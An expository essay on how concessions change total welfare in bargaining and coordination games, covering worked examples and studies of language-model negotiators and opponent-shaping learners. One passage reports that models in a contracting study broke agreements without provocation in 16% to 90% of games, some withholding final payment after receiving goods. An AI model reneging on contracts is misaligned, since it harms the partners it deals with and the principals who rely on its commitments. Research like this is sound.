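A concession can lower the total even if the partner learns nothing from it and never changes its behaviour. This cannot happen when two parties bargain only over a price. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as 60. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10. If the buyer then offers 5 more, the buyer loses 5 and the seller gains 5. Every price between 60 and 100 gives them 40 to share, so the total depends only on whether they reach a deal and, if delay reduces their gains, how soon.

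When the parties negotiating over several goods value them differently, the total value of the deal is higher if each good goes to the party that values it more. A negotiator that concedes has to choose which goods to give up, and if it chooses poorly, it can lose more than its partner gains.

### One book, two hats and three balls

Take again the pool of one book, two hats and three balls. A book, a hat and a ball are worth 4, 3 and 0 to player 1, and 1, 0 and 3 to player 2. There are 24 ways to divide the pool. If player 1 takes b books, h hats and k balls, and player 2 takes the rest, then

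u₁ = 4b + 3h,

u₂ = (1 − b) + 3(3 − k),

W = 10 + 3b + 3h − 3k.

The total payoff is highest, at 19, when player 1 gets the book and both hats and player 2 gets the balls. Player 1's payoff is then 10 and player 2's is 9. Each item that goes to the wrong player lowers the total by 3, so the total falls to 1 if all six items do.

Suppose player 1 starts from the best split and also concedes the book. Player 1's payoff falls from 10 to 6, player 2's rises from 9 to 10, and the total falls from 19 to 16. The new split is still Pareto-efficient, because player 2 has everything it values and player 1 has both hats. An evaluator that checks only for Pareto efficiency would miss the drop in total welfare.

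If player 1 begins by claiming the whole pool, the payoffs are 10 and 0. The effect of backing down then depends on which item player 1 gives up.

| Player 1 gives up | Player 1's loss | Player 2's gain | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| The book | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| One hat | 3 | 0 | −3 |

If player 1 gives up all three balls, its payoff does not fall and the total rises from 10 to 19. Negotiators would call this a concession because player 1 retreats from a demand. If each ball were worth 0.5 to player 1, it would also be a concession in the strict sense, because player 1 would lose 1.5. Player 2 would gain 9, so the total would rise by 7.5.

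Player 1 can avoid some of these mistakes without knowing anything about player 2. The balls are worthless to player 1, so giving them up first can't lower the total. Choosing whether to give up the book or a hat is harder. Player 1 loses less by giving up a hat, but player 2 has no use for it, and player 1 can find that out only from player 2's offers or messages. If the players settle before they learn what the other values, their total payoff can be much lower than it could have been. For example, splitting each kind of item as evenly as possible might give player 1 the book, one hat and one ball, for payoffs of 7 and 6. Both players would prefer the best split, which gives them 10 and 9.

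### Accommodation between people

People who care about their relationship may settle early in this way. Curhan, Neale and colleagues (2008) studied negotiators who give way to protect the relationship in *Relational Accommodation in Negotiation*. Participants acted out a job negotiation set in either an egalitarian or a hierarchical organisation. Pairs in the egalitarian setting reached agreements worth less in total than pairs in the hierarchical one, but felt better about each other afterwards. Pairs of women also reached agreements worth less in total than pairs of men, and felt better about each other.

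Fry, Firestone and Williams (1983) compared how dating couples and mixed-sex pairs of strangers negotiated, and found that the couples tended to reach agreements with lower joint gains. If each partner is anxious to avoid a quarrel, neither may hold out long enough to discover that they want different things.

Both studies measured joint outcomes, so their results apply directly to the total. The researchers could not randomly assign people to be couples, and couples may differ from strangers in other ways. The comparison between women and men has the same weakness. The organisational setting in the job negotiation is better evidence because the experimenters chose it. The economic totals also leave out the value of goodwill, which may be worth a few lost points in one negotiation to two people who will deal with each other for years.

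### Offers designed to be accepted

Language models also tend to make offers that their partners will readily accept. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns proposing swaps of one colour for another, and the game ends after nine proposals.

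The 216 human participants played in groups of three, with two, three or four colours, and could earn their gains as a bonus. The researchers then gave groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents the same starting positions. A Bayesian agent estimates the other players' values, updates those estimates after each response, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

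Qian and colleagues measured joint surplus, the sum of the three players' gains, as a share of the most the group could gain without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. In the three-colour game, people reached 59% and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45% across the versions of the game. The Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%.

The similar results for people and GPT-4o came from different behaviour. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have brought them little gain or a loss. Other models usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, yet their groups earned the most.

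The arithmetic of a trade helps to explain this. Suppose player A gives player B x blue chips for y green ones, and they value a blue chip at v_A and v_B. Then

A's gain = 0.5y − v_A·x,

B's gain = v_B·x − 0.5y,

change in the total = x(v_B − v_A).

Both players value green chips equally, so a player that accepts fewer of them transfers money to its partner without changing their combined payoff, as in a negotiation over a price. The combined payoff falls if blue chips go to a player who values them less. For example, a green chip might be worth $0.50 to both players, and a blue chip $0.80 to A and $0.60 to B. If A then gives B five blue chips for four green ones, A loses $2 and B gains $1, so their combined payoff falls by $1.

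A trade that benefits both players must raise the total, since the third player's chips do not change. The Bayesian agents proposed and accepted only trades that benefited themselves, so every completed trade between them raised the total. A model that offers trades at a loss to itself can lower the total, because its loss may exceed its partner's gain. Qian and colleagues also found many cases in which a generous model could not make a more profitable trade later because it had already given away the chips.

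Each group contained only people, only models or only Bayesian agents, so the results do not show how much a generous model would lose to a tougher partner. The Bayesian agents also had an advantage, because the researchers designed them for this game and their partners accepted any gain, however small. People often refuse offers they consider unfair, so the same demands might produce fewer trades with human partners.

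### Knowing what the partner wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tests whether better information about the partner helps a negotiator choose what to give up. Copies of a language model, Qwen3-235B, act as the buyer and seller of a car and negotiate over ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Each side has its own random weights for these terms. In some negotiations, one or both sides also receive a ranked summary of what the other side cares about.

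For each new offer, the study calculates two scores from the terms' values, scaled from 0 to 1:

concession = the sum, over the terms the agent mentioned when reasoning about its partner, of any movement in the direction that it believed the partner preferred,

own gain = the average movement in the agent's own preferred direction on the terms that matter most to it.

An agent that trades well should give way on something its partner wants while gaining on its own priorities. The models understood their partners fairly well. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's main priorities were correct. But when the models made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. If only one side had the extra information, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions.

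When the two sides wanted different options on the car's model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers did not make up for the loss with a higher price. On average, the final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals where the buyer did.

Conceding something for nothing in return hurts the seller, but it lowers total welfare only if the seller valued the option more than the buyer did. The concession score measures how far the offer moved, not how much the partner gained. In the earlier example, giving up the book and giving up a ball would both count as concessions. Total welfare has to be calculated from the two sides' utilities, which the study also reports, scaled so that 0 is the point at which a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract. The last column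 below adds a simple calculation that counts each failed negotiation as zero.

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total per deal | Failed talks | Total per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

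When only the seller had the information, the seller lost 0.044 per deal and the buyer gained 0.069, so the seller's accommodation coincided with a slightly higher total in the deals that succeeded. But more talks failed, which more than cancelled the gain. If the hardest negotiations were the ones that failed, part of the apparent gain per deal may also come from leaving them out of the average.

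The increase in failures is uncertain. Each row covers only 100 negotiations, and when a second experiment repeated the condition in which neither side was informed, 5% of the talks failed, compared with 13% in the first. There is fairly strong evidence that sellers gave things away for nothing, but only weak evidence that this lowered the total.

The second experiment also tested a remedy that required both models to name something to give up and something to demand in return before each offer. Among informed models, this brought deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. Each side's package of concessions and demands could be sensible by itself, but the two packages were often incompatible.

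### Higher surplus for one side

A price concession always looks bad in a study that reports only the tested agent's own payoff, even though the concession leaves the total payoff unchanged. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* presents a benchmark of this type, TERMS-Bench. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as buyers and sellers in 1,800 price negotiations each. Every model faced the same simulated negotiator, which had a hidden price limit and followed fixed rules.

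The surplus measure is the tested agent's own gain, as a share of the gap between the two sides' price limits. A failed negotiation counts as zero. When a deal was possible, 12 of the 13 models reached one at least 95% of the time, but their surplus ranged from 0.522 to 0.694. Since the two sides' shares of any deal add to 1, subtracting the agent's surplus from its agreement rate gives an estimate of the partner's surplus.

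| Agent | Own surplus | Partner's surplus, estimated | Total (agreement rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.299 | 0.993 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 0.265 | 0.951 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 0.477 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.333 | 0.522 |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest total of the 13 models but the second-lowest surplus for itself. GLM-5.1 yielded less and earned almost a third more for itself, but more of its negotiations failed, and its total was slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues also found that all 13 models earned less when the partner's messages gave real clues to its attitude, which they attribute partly to excessive concessions after friendly messages. In a price negotiation, such concessions lose money for the agent's owner but don't reduce the total.

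Researchers can train a model to concede less. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* with SocialRL, a method that trained a small four-billion-parameter model on complete negotiations by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. After each negotiation, the model received a reward that depended on its own result and gave no weight to its partner's.

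In CaSiNo, one of the six training tasks, two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper values a package of its first-priority good at 5, its second at 4 and its third at 3. Before training, the model often conceded too much when the other camper refused a request. In one game it asked for all three food packages, and after one refusal it asked for only one. Training reduced the share of games that Hua and colleagues classed as over-conceding from 17.3% to 13.6%. A version of the model trained only to imitate example negotiations over-conceded in 29.4% of games.

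The model's own reported utility for this task rose from 0.476 to 0.503 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on total welfare depends on which goods the model kept. If food is its first priority, the model loses 10 points by giving up two packages of it. The partner gains 10, 8 or 6 points, depending on whether food is its first, second or third priority, so the total stays the same or falls by 2 or 4. Keeping first-priority goods therefore can't lower the total in this game as long as the two sides still reach a deal. Keeping second-priority goods can lower it, because each package is worth 4 points to the model but might be worth 5 to the partner.

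The trained model mostly kept its first and second priorities and conceded the third. This probably raised total welfare in many games, but that can't be confirmed from the model's utility alone.

Firmness can hurt the partner, as it did in a scheduling task where the model had to agree on a meeting time with someone whose preferences opposed those of the person it represented. A version of the model scheduled a meeting in 92% of games before training on this task but in only 74% afterward, though the times then suited its own side much better. If the two sides' preferences were exact opposites, every meeting would have the same total value, so the drop in meetings would have reduced the total by about a fifth.

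### A program that concedes on its own target

A negotiator can concede a great deal without wasting value. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a simple program built to concede. In the main test, a customer and a caterer agree on a written contract for five deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, one every two weeks. The caterer faces changing ingredient prices, spoilage and incomplete deliveries from its suppliers, and the customer does not know how likely these are.

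The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol. Every pairing of the three negotiated three times under each of six sets of conditions, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. Sajja and colleagues calculated both sides' expected utility from each contract in dollars, so the two amounts can be added to measure total welfare.

The program starts with a high target for its own utility and lowers it towards what it would get without a deal. If T is the maximum number of turns, its target at turn t is

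target = no-deal utility + (opening target − no-deal utility) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/5)).

The program concedes quickly. After 10 of the 100 turns it has given up 63% of the distance between its opening target and its no-deal utility, and after 50 turns it has given up 87%. On each turn it follows these steps:

1. If the partner's last offer meets the current target, it accepts.
2. Otherwise, it generates 10,000 random variations of that offer, changing each payment by up to $30 and each quantity by up to four.
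3. It proposes one of the variations that meets its current target without exceeding it by much. If there is none, it repeats its previous offer.

The program therefore concedes by lowering its target utility and has no fixed list of terms to give up. Many contracts may be equally good for it at a given target. Because it starts from the partner's last offer, it tends to choose one that keeps much of what the partner asked for. In the example with the balls, player 1 gets 10 from the book and hats whether or not it also takes the balls. If player 2 has just asked for all three balls, a counter-offer close to that request lets player 2 keep them. Player 1 gives up the book only when its target has fallen far enough. The program also checks each proposal against its own estimate of what the contract is worth, which prevents it from giving away more than its target allows.

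The language models did well when conditions were predictable, and some of their contracts were optimal. When uncertainty was high and customer valuations were low, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that, on average, left both sides better off than no deal. The program could find mutually beneficial contracts even under those conditions, and its advantage over the models grew as conditions became less predictable.

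In these contracts, payments from the customer to the caterer cancel out of the total, but quantities affect it. In that difficult setting, the customer values a pizza at $12 and a soup at $3. Tomatoes cost the caterer $2.50 on average, but only about three quarters of an order arrives, so each tomato received costs about $3.33. A soup needs one tomato, so each additional bowl costs more to make than it is worth to the customer, even before counting spoilage. The caterer therefore lowers the total if it improves its offer by promising more soup, but leaves it unchanged if it cuts the price instead.

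The comparison favours the program in one respect, because Sajja and colleagues ran it with many different assumptions about each side's no-deal utility and plotted the best contracts, while each result for the models is an average of three negotiations. The models' contracts were also poor for reasons other than bad concessions. Few of them covered what should happen if a delivery fell short, and only 77% met the study's standard of a 95% chance that the caterer could fulfil them. The study shows that a negotiator can concede steadily and still reach efficient contracts, but for these reasons it does not prove that the models conceded too much.

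Finally, the utilities assume that each side keeps its promises as long as the other does. In separate tests with cooperative partners, the models broke their contracts without provocation in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. Some customers withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. This changes who gets the money, but a caterer that stops delivering can also reduce total welfare.

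### When a poor split is better than no deal

A concession that lowers the total of a finished deal can still raise the expected total if it prevents the talks from failing. Return to the best split of the book, hats and balls, with payoffs of 10 and 9. Suppose player 2 demands the book as well and will walk away with probability p if player 1 refuses. Both get nothing without a deal. Refusing gives an expected total of 19(1 − p), while conceding the book gives 16 for certain. Conceding is better for the total if

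19(1 − p) < 16, or p > 3/19 ≈ 16%.

Player 1 expects 10(1 − p) from refusing and gets 6 from conceding, so it gains by conceding only if p, the risk of failure, is above 40%. If p is between 16% and 40%, conceding lowers player 1's expected payoff but raises the expected total, even though the book goes to the player who values it less.

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues also tested simple programs that moved a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards their price limit with each offer. A program that moved 1% reached a deal in 92.2% of the cases where one was possible and had a surplus of 0.273, while one that moved 30% reached a deal in 99.9% and had a surplus of 0.387. This is some evidence that, with this simulated partner, conceding too slowly lowered both the agent's own surplus and the total.

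Delay can destroy value as well. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller, both language models, agreed on a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller. Before delay costs, the models reached 95.4% of the maximum joint surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. At the delay costs Liang and Xu assumed, the delay wasted 21% to 34% of the maximum joint surplus.

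Conceding earlier on the payment would have avoided some of this loss, because the payment only moves money between the two sides, but conceding earlier on the quantity could have fixed the deal at the wrong size. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and reached 98.9% of the possible surplus, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and reached 91.0%.

The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable models never did. Such a contract can still produce a higher total than no deal. If one firm loses 2 and the other gains 12, their combined gain is 10, compared with 0 if they make no deal, even though the first firm would have been better off walking away.

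## When both agents yield, or both refuse to

Negotiators see each offer before answering it, but agents that act at the same time have to guess what the other will do. A concession that would have helped the pair can then fail because the partner also concedes, and holding out can do great damage if the partner does the same. Both failures can happen even when each agent knows exactly what the other wants.

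### Each chooses the other's favourite

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but must each choose an event without talking. Player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers the football. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives the game these payoffs.

| | Player 2 goes to the opera | Player 2 goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
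| Player 1 goes to the opera | 3, 2 (total 5) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Player 1 goes to the football | 0, 0 (total 0) | 2, 3 (total 5) |

If both players insist on their own favourite, both get nothing. Either could gain 2 and raise the total from 0 to 5 by giving way. But if both give way, player 1 goes alone to the football, player 2 goes alone to the opera, and the total is still 0.

Players who can't tell what the other will do may randomise. Let q be the probability that player 2 goes to the opera. Player 1 then expects 3q from the opera and 2(1 − q) from the football, and these are equal when q = 2/5. Player 2 is in the mirror-image position, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes to its own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet with probability

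(3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25,

and the expected total is 5 × 12/25 = 2.4. Each player expects 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by always giving way to a partner who always insists.

Now suppose that each player cares only about the other's payoff. Player 1 values a meeting at the opera at 2 and a meeting at the football at 3, because those are player 2's payoffs. Player 2 values them at 3 and 2. They have swapped preferences, so they still disagree, but now player 1 wants the football and player 2 wants the opera. When they randomise, each goes to the venue the other originally preferred with probability 3/5. They again meet 12 times in 25, and the total is again 2.4.

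A selfless player and a selfish one have no such conflict, since both rank the same event first. Two players who each want the highest total do only slightly better than two selfish ones. Meeting at either event gives a total of 5, so they have no reason to prefer one, and if each tosses a coin the expected total is 2.5. The economist Kenneth Corts has shown that altruism can even create a coordination problem where selfish players would have none. A couple who face this choice repeatedly could take turns, but they would still have to agree on whose turn comes first.

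### One driver swerves, or both

In Chicken, the drivers' total payoff is 2R if both swerve, T + S if only one does, and 2P if neither does and they crash. When only one swerves, that driver gets S and the one who keeps straight gets T. The payoffs satisfy T > R > S > P.

Starting from a crash, the first driver to swerve changes the total by (T + S) − 2P. This is always positive, and that driver's own payoff rises by S − P. If the other driver then swerves too, the total changes by 2R − (T + S), as in the GT-HarmBench scenarios. One driver yielding therefore gives a higher total than both yielding whenever

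T + S > 2R.

Suppose two companies claim the same radio frequency. If one backs down, it earns 0 and the other earns 10. If both back down and share the frequency, interference cuts their earnings to 4 each. If both fight for it in court, each loses 5. The total is 10 when one company backs down, 8 when both do and −10 when neither does. If a company that holds the frequency agrees to share it, its earnings fall from 10 to 4 and its rival's rise from 0 to 4. Sharing therefore lowers the total by 2, although it raises the lowest payoff.

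Many studies of Chicken exclude this case. Hutter (2020) notes in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that researchers often assume R > (T + S)/2, which makes mutual yielding the outcome with the highest total.

### Acting as if the partner will adapt

A driver in Chicken who is sure that the other will respond sensibly has a reason never to swerve. A Stackelberg strategy applies this reasoning to any game. The player works out the partner's best response, BR(x), to each of its own strategies x, then chooses the x that maximises its own payoff, u₁(x, BR(x)). In Chicken, the best response to going straight is to swerve, so a Stackelberg player goes straight. In Battle of the Sexes, it goes to its own favourite event.

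This works well against a partner that adapts. Waldner and colleagues simulated agents that reason this way, as models of people who know all the payoffs, and paired them with agents that learned by trial and error. The learners gave way in both games. But when two of the Stackelberg agents played each other, they went to different events every evening in Battle of the Sexes. In Chicken, both went straight and each lost 10 per round. They never changed their choices because they considered only the payoff table, not their partner's past moves.

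Learning agents can seldom calculate an exact best response. Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, show that many methods of opponent shaping nevertheless approximate a Stackelberg strategy. Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how one's own behaviour changes what the other agent learns. One well-known method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), replaces both parts of the calculation with small steps. If the numbers x and y describe the agent's strategy and its partner's, then

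predicted y = y + α × (slope of u₂ as y changes),

new x = x + η × (slope of u₁(x, predicted y) as x changes),

where α and η are step sizes. The first line assumes that the partner will improve its own payoff a little, as a naive learner would. The second line moves x in the direction that pays best after the partner's step, and it counts the influence of x on that step. Without this influence the method is called LookAhead, which anticipates the partner but doesn't try to steer it. A method called the Good Shepherd simulates many steps by the partner instead of one, which brings it closer to a full best response.

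Two Stackelberg players do well in many games. In Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters get the most by hunting a stag together. Each player can expect its partner to follow if it chooses the stag, so both choose it.

In Levi and colleagues' version of Chicken, by contrast, both drivers get 0 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets −1 while the other gets 1, and each gets −100 if they crash. Two Stackelberg players both go straight, each expecting 1, and each gets −100. If one had swerved, the total would have been 0 instead of −200. If the other had swerved too, the total would still have been 0, because T + S equals 2R with these payoffs.

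### Giving way in the Tandem game

The Tandem game shows how much two such players can lose, and who gains when one of them gives way. Each player picks a number, x for player 1 and y for player 2, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −(x + y)² + 2x,

u₂ = −(x + y)² + 2y.

Each player gains by choosing a higher number, but both lose if the sum is large. Whatever number x player 1 chooses, player 2's best response is y = 1 − x, which keeps the sum at 1. Player 1 then gets 2x − 1, so if it is self-interested and expects this response, it picks the highest number it can. Levi and colleagues let the players choose numbers between −2 and 3, so player 1 picks 3.

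They also consider an egalitarian player, which expects the same selfish response but wants to maximize the lower of the two payoffs. With y = 1 − x, the payoffs are 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x, and the lower one peaks at x = 0.5, where both are 0.

| Player 1 picks | Player 2 picks | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (self-interested) | 3 (self-interested) | −30 | −30 | −60 |
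| 3 (self-interested) | 0.5 (egalitarian) | −6.24 | −11.24 | −17.48 |
| 0.5 (egalitarian) | 0.5 (egalitarian) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players are self-interested and player 2 becomes egalitarian, player 2's own payoff rises by 18.76 and player 1's by 23.76. If player 1 then does the same, it gains another 6.24. Each player is better off being egalitarian whatever the other does, so giving way raises both the total and the player's own payoff. Strictly, this isn't a concession, because the player gives up nothing. A player that gives way alone ends up with 5 less than its partner, but that would matter only to an agent that cares about beating its partner rather than about its own payoff.

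The upper limit of 3 determines how large the losses are, but the egalitarian choice is better for any upper limit above 0.5. It matters more that neither player adjusts its number after choosing. If player 1 picks 3 and player 2 responds, player 2 picks −2 and the payoffs are 5 and −5, so the total is 0, the same as for two egalitarian players. Insisting on the highest number therefore benefits a player whose partner adapts, and it leads to heavy losses only when the partner insists too.

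### Learning which objective to pursue

An agent often doesn't know which kind of partner it will face, so Levi and colleagues generalise the Stackelberg strategy to other objectives. The agent maximises a chosen welfare function while assuming that its partner will respond selfishly. The function can be the agent's own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs, or a fairness score that is highest when the payoffs are equal. They call the result a welfare equilibrium.

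None of these three functions works in every game. In Chicken, the egalitarian objective leads each driver to swerve about 99% of the time, with an expected payoff of about −0.01 each. If either driver swerved more often, the other would have a reason to go straight.

In the paper's version of Battle of the Sexes, a meeting pays 2 to one player and 1 to the other. The lower payoff is 1 at either event, so the egalitarian objective does not favour either one. The fairness objective leads both players to randomise, and each gets 0.67 on average, for a total of 1.33 out of a possible 3. In another game designed for the paper, fairness-minded players get 0 each, egalitarian players get 2 and 3, and self-interested players get −4 and −1.

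To choose between the objectives, Levi and colleagues propose Welfare Function Search, which lets an agent find out from its own payoffs which objective serves it best. In their Chicken experiment it worked as follows:

1. The agent plays 100 separate games and picks one of the three objectives at random for each.
2. In each game, a version of LOLA trains the agent's strategy towards that objective for 1,000 steps.
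3. The agent records the payoff it received at the end, whichever objective it was pursuing.
4. Both players start again with fresh strategies. For each new game, the agent draws one earlier result at random for each objective and adopts the objective whose result was best.

The experiment ran for three such rounds. Agents that faced naive learners settled on maximizing their own payoff and earned as much as ordinary LOLA agents. Agents that faced copies of themselves dropped that objective for a mixture of the egalitarian and fairness objectives and did not crash, whereas two ordinary LOLA agents did.

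The agent doesn't have to be altruistic to run this search, since it judges every objective by its own reward. For the same reason, a partner that stays self-interested could exploit the agent. In the Tandem game, the best reply to such a partner is to be egalitarian and accept −11.24, so the search would probably settle there.

The method also requires many fresh starts against the same partner, and LOLA requires access to the partner's payoffs and current strategy. The egalitarian and fairness objectives depend on the scale of each player's payoffs. Levi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by dividing by what each player would lose if both insisted, but the agent would first have to work out those losses.

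### Learners that can predict each other

Two drivers might avoid a crash if each knew what the other was about to do. Hutter tested this idea in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken with learners that could predict each other's actions and respond to the prediction. A learner had to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand, because otherwise the two would have gone on predicting each other's predictions forever.

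After each round, the learners adjusted their strategies with LOLA or with SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a LOLA variant that steers the partner less when steering would pull the learner too far off course. Hutter varied α, the step size each learner expected of its partner, and kept the actual step size at 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, learners that combined prediction with shaping were almost certain to reach mutual cooperation when α was about 3. Naive learners always ended in mutual defection, even though they could predict each other.

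In Chicken, each player got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it got 0 and the other got 40. Naive learners ended with one always swerving and the other always going straight, for a total of 40 instead of the possible 60. Two LOLA learners reached mutual swerving most often at some intermediate values of α. Two SOS learners did no better than naive ones at any value of α. A learner with α = 3 could get a partner with α = 1 to swerve almost every time and earn close to 40 itself.

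The worst outcomes came from the simplified versions of the formulas originally proposed for LOLA and SOS. With a large α, these could lead both learners to go straight, for a total of −60. Each learner calculated that the other was about to swerve and so had no reason to swerve itself. SOS was designed to avoid such behaviour, but it failed in this way because it keeps its steps broadly in line with LookAhead's, and LookAhead already relies on the other learner's next move.

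Hutter also asked which learner two owners would choose if each wanted the best result for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, α = 3 is close to the best choice against every opponent, and two such learners get nearly 30 each. In Chicken, α = 3 is again the best choice, but two such learners average only about 20 each, the same as naive learners.

In the Tandem game, the owners' choice between LOLA and SOS is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two SOS learners earn more than two LOLA learners, but each owner does better with LOLA whatever the other picks. The loss in total payoff when both pick LOLA grows with α. According to Hutter's formula for where two LOLA learners settle, the total is about −0.8 at α = 0.1 and −12 at α = 0.25, compared with 0 for naive learners.

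This looks like the reverse of Levi and colleagues' result in the same game, where the accommodating choice was better for the player that made it. The difference is probably that their egalitarian player picks 0.5 and stays there, so a partner that insists on 3 only hurts itself. An SOS learner keeps adjusting its number, so a LOLA learner can push it down step by step, and continuing to give way was not profitable.

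### Shapers against other shapers

More recent experiments also show that shaping does little harm to the total payoff in Chicken as long as the partner adapts. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to shape another copy of the model that learned naively. When both copies learned naively, they averaged 2.00 each in repeated Chicken, because one of them eventually yielded in every run. With a shaper, the partner always yielded, and the shaper averaged 2.98 to the partner's 1.01. Shaping thus determined which agent yielded but barely changed the total, which went from 4.00 to 3.99. However, every shaper in these experiments faced a naive learner.

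In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) held a tournament in which shapers also played each other. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Two established shapers, M-FOS and SHAPER, went straight, possibly because they had trained only against naive learners. They had the lowest scores of all when they played copies of themselves. M-FOS came last among the seven methods in the Chicken tournament, and a naive learner that simply adapted to its partner came second.

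The researchers' own method, DUOS, uses a neural network to decide how an agent should change its strategy after each match. The network had trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma before it played Chicken. Against M-FOS and SHAPER, DUOS refused to yield and mostly crashed. If it had yielded, it would have earned 1 instead of 0 and its partner would have earned 4, so each crash in this tournament lowered the pair's total payoff by 5.

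Yet DUOS had the highest score in Chicken when it played a copy of itself, and a version trained only against copies learned within 12 matches that both should swerve. Its training rewards help explain the difference. Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs when copies played each other, but credited DUOS with only its own payoff when it played any other partner.

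### Dividing disks without talking

Researchers can use the Bargaining Table game to measure how much is lost when a player refuses to yield to a human partner. The board is a nine-by-nine grid with one square for each player and several numbered disks. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk either to itself or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

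*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compares several ways of playing. Under the "greedy" strategy, a player claims every disk. Under the "cooperative" strategy, each disk is assigned to the player whose square is closer. The table gives the paper's reported payoffs, summed over ten boards. The human choices come from 93 university students.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Total |
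|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Greedy | People | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Cooperative | People | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Language model | People | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| People | Greedy | −10.6 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
| People | Cooperative | 38.5 | 37.3 | 75.7 |
| Greedy | Greedy | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

Against a human partner, a greedy player 1 earns 5.8 more than a cooperative one, but the partner gets 45 less. Switching from greedy to cooperative play is therefore a concession in the strict sense, and the partner gains almost eight times what the conceder loses. These figures leave out any reaction by the partner, who might stop giving way to a greedy player after a few boards.

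If both players are greedy, they disagree about every disk. Each loses 20.8, which implies that the disks are worth 104 in all. If one player instead let the other have every disk, the yielding player's payoff would rise from −20.8 to 0, and the total would rise from −41.6 to 104. But if both players gave every disk away, they would again disagree about all of them, and the total would still be −41.6.

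The cooperative strategy avoids both failures because it doesn't depend on how generous a player is. Two players who used it would measure the same distances, so they would agree on how to divide the disks, except for any that lay equally close to both.

The language model, GPT-oss, played much like the cooperative strategy without being instructed to. Its smaller version, with about 20 billion parameters, was more sensitive to instructions than the larger one. With no extra instruction, the smaller version earned 28.5 and its human partners 18.8. When told to maximise its own payoff, it earned 25.3 and its partners 15.0. The instruction lowered both sides' payoffs without turning the model into the greedy strategy. When told instead to anticipate the other player and prefer disks that player was unlikely to claim, the model earned 24.3 and its partners 26.4, which raised the total by 3.4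 compared with no extra instruction.

Many coordination problems have no obvious rule like distance. Players must then look for a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out to everyone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tested this with questions that have no right answer, where players earn points only if their answers match. Given five times of the week to choose from, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly picked Saturday night, while language models divided mainly between two answers. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, the models nearly always picked Saturday night too.

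Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, the larger version of the model, often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two models that both chose the first one could easily end up with different options.

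## How a learning partner responds to an agent that keeps conceding

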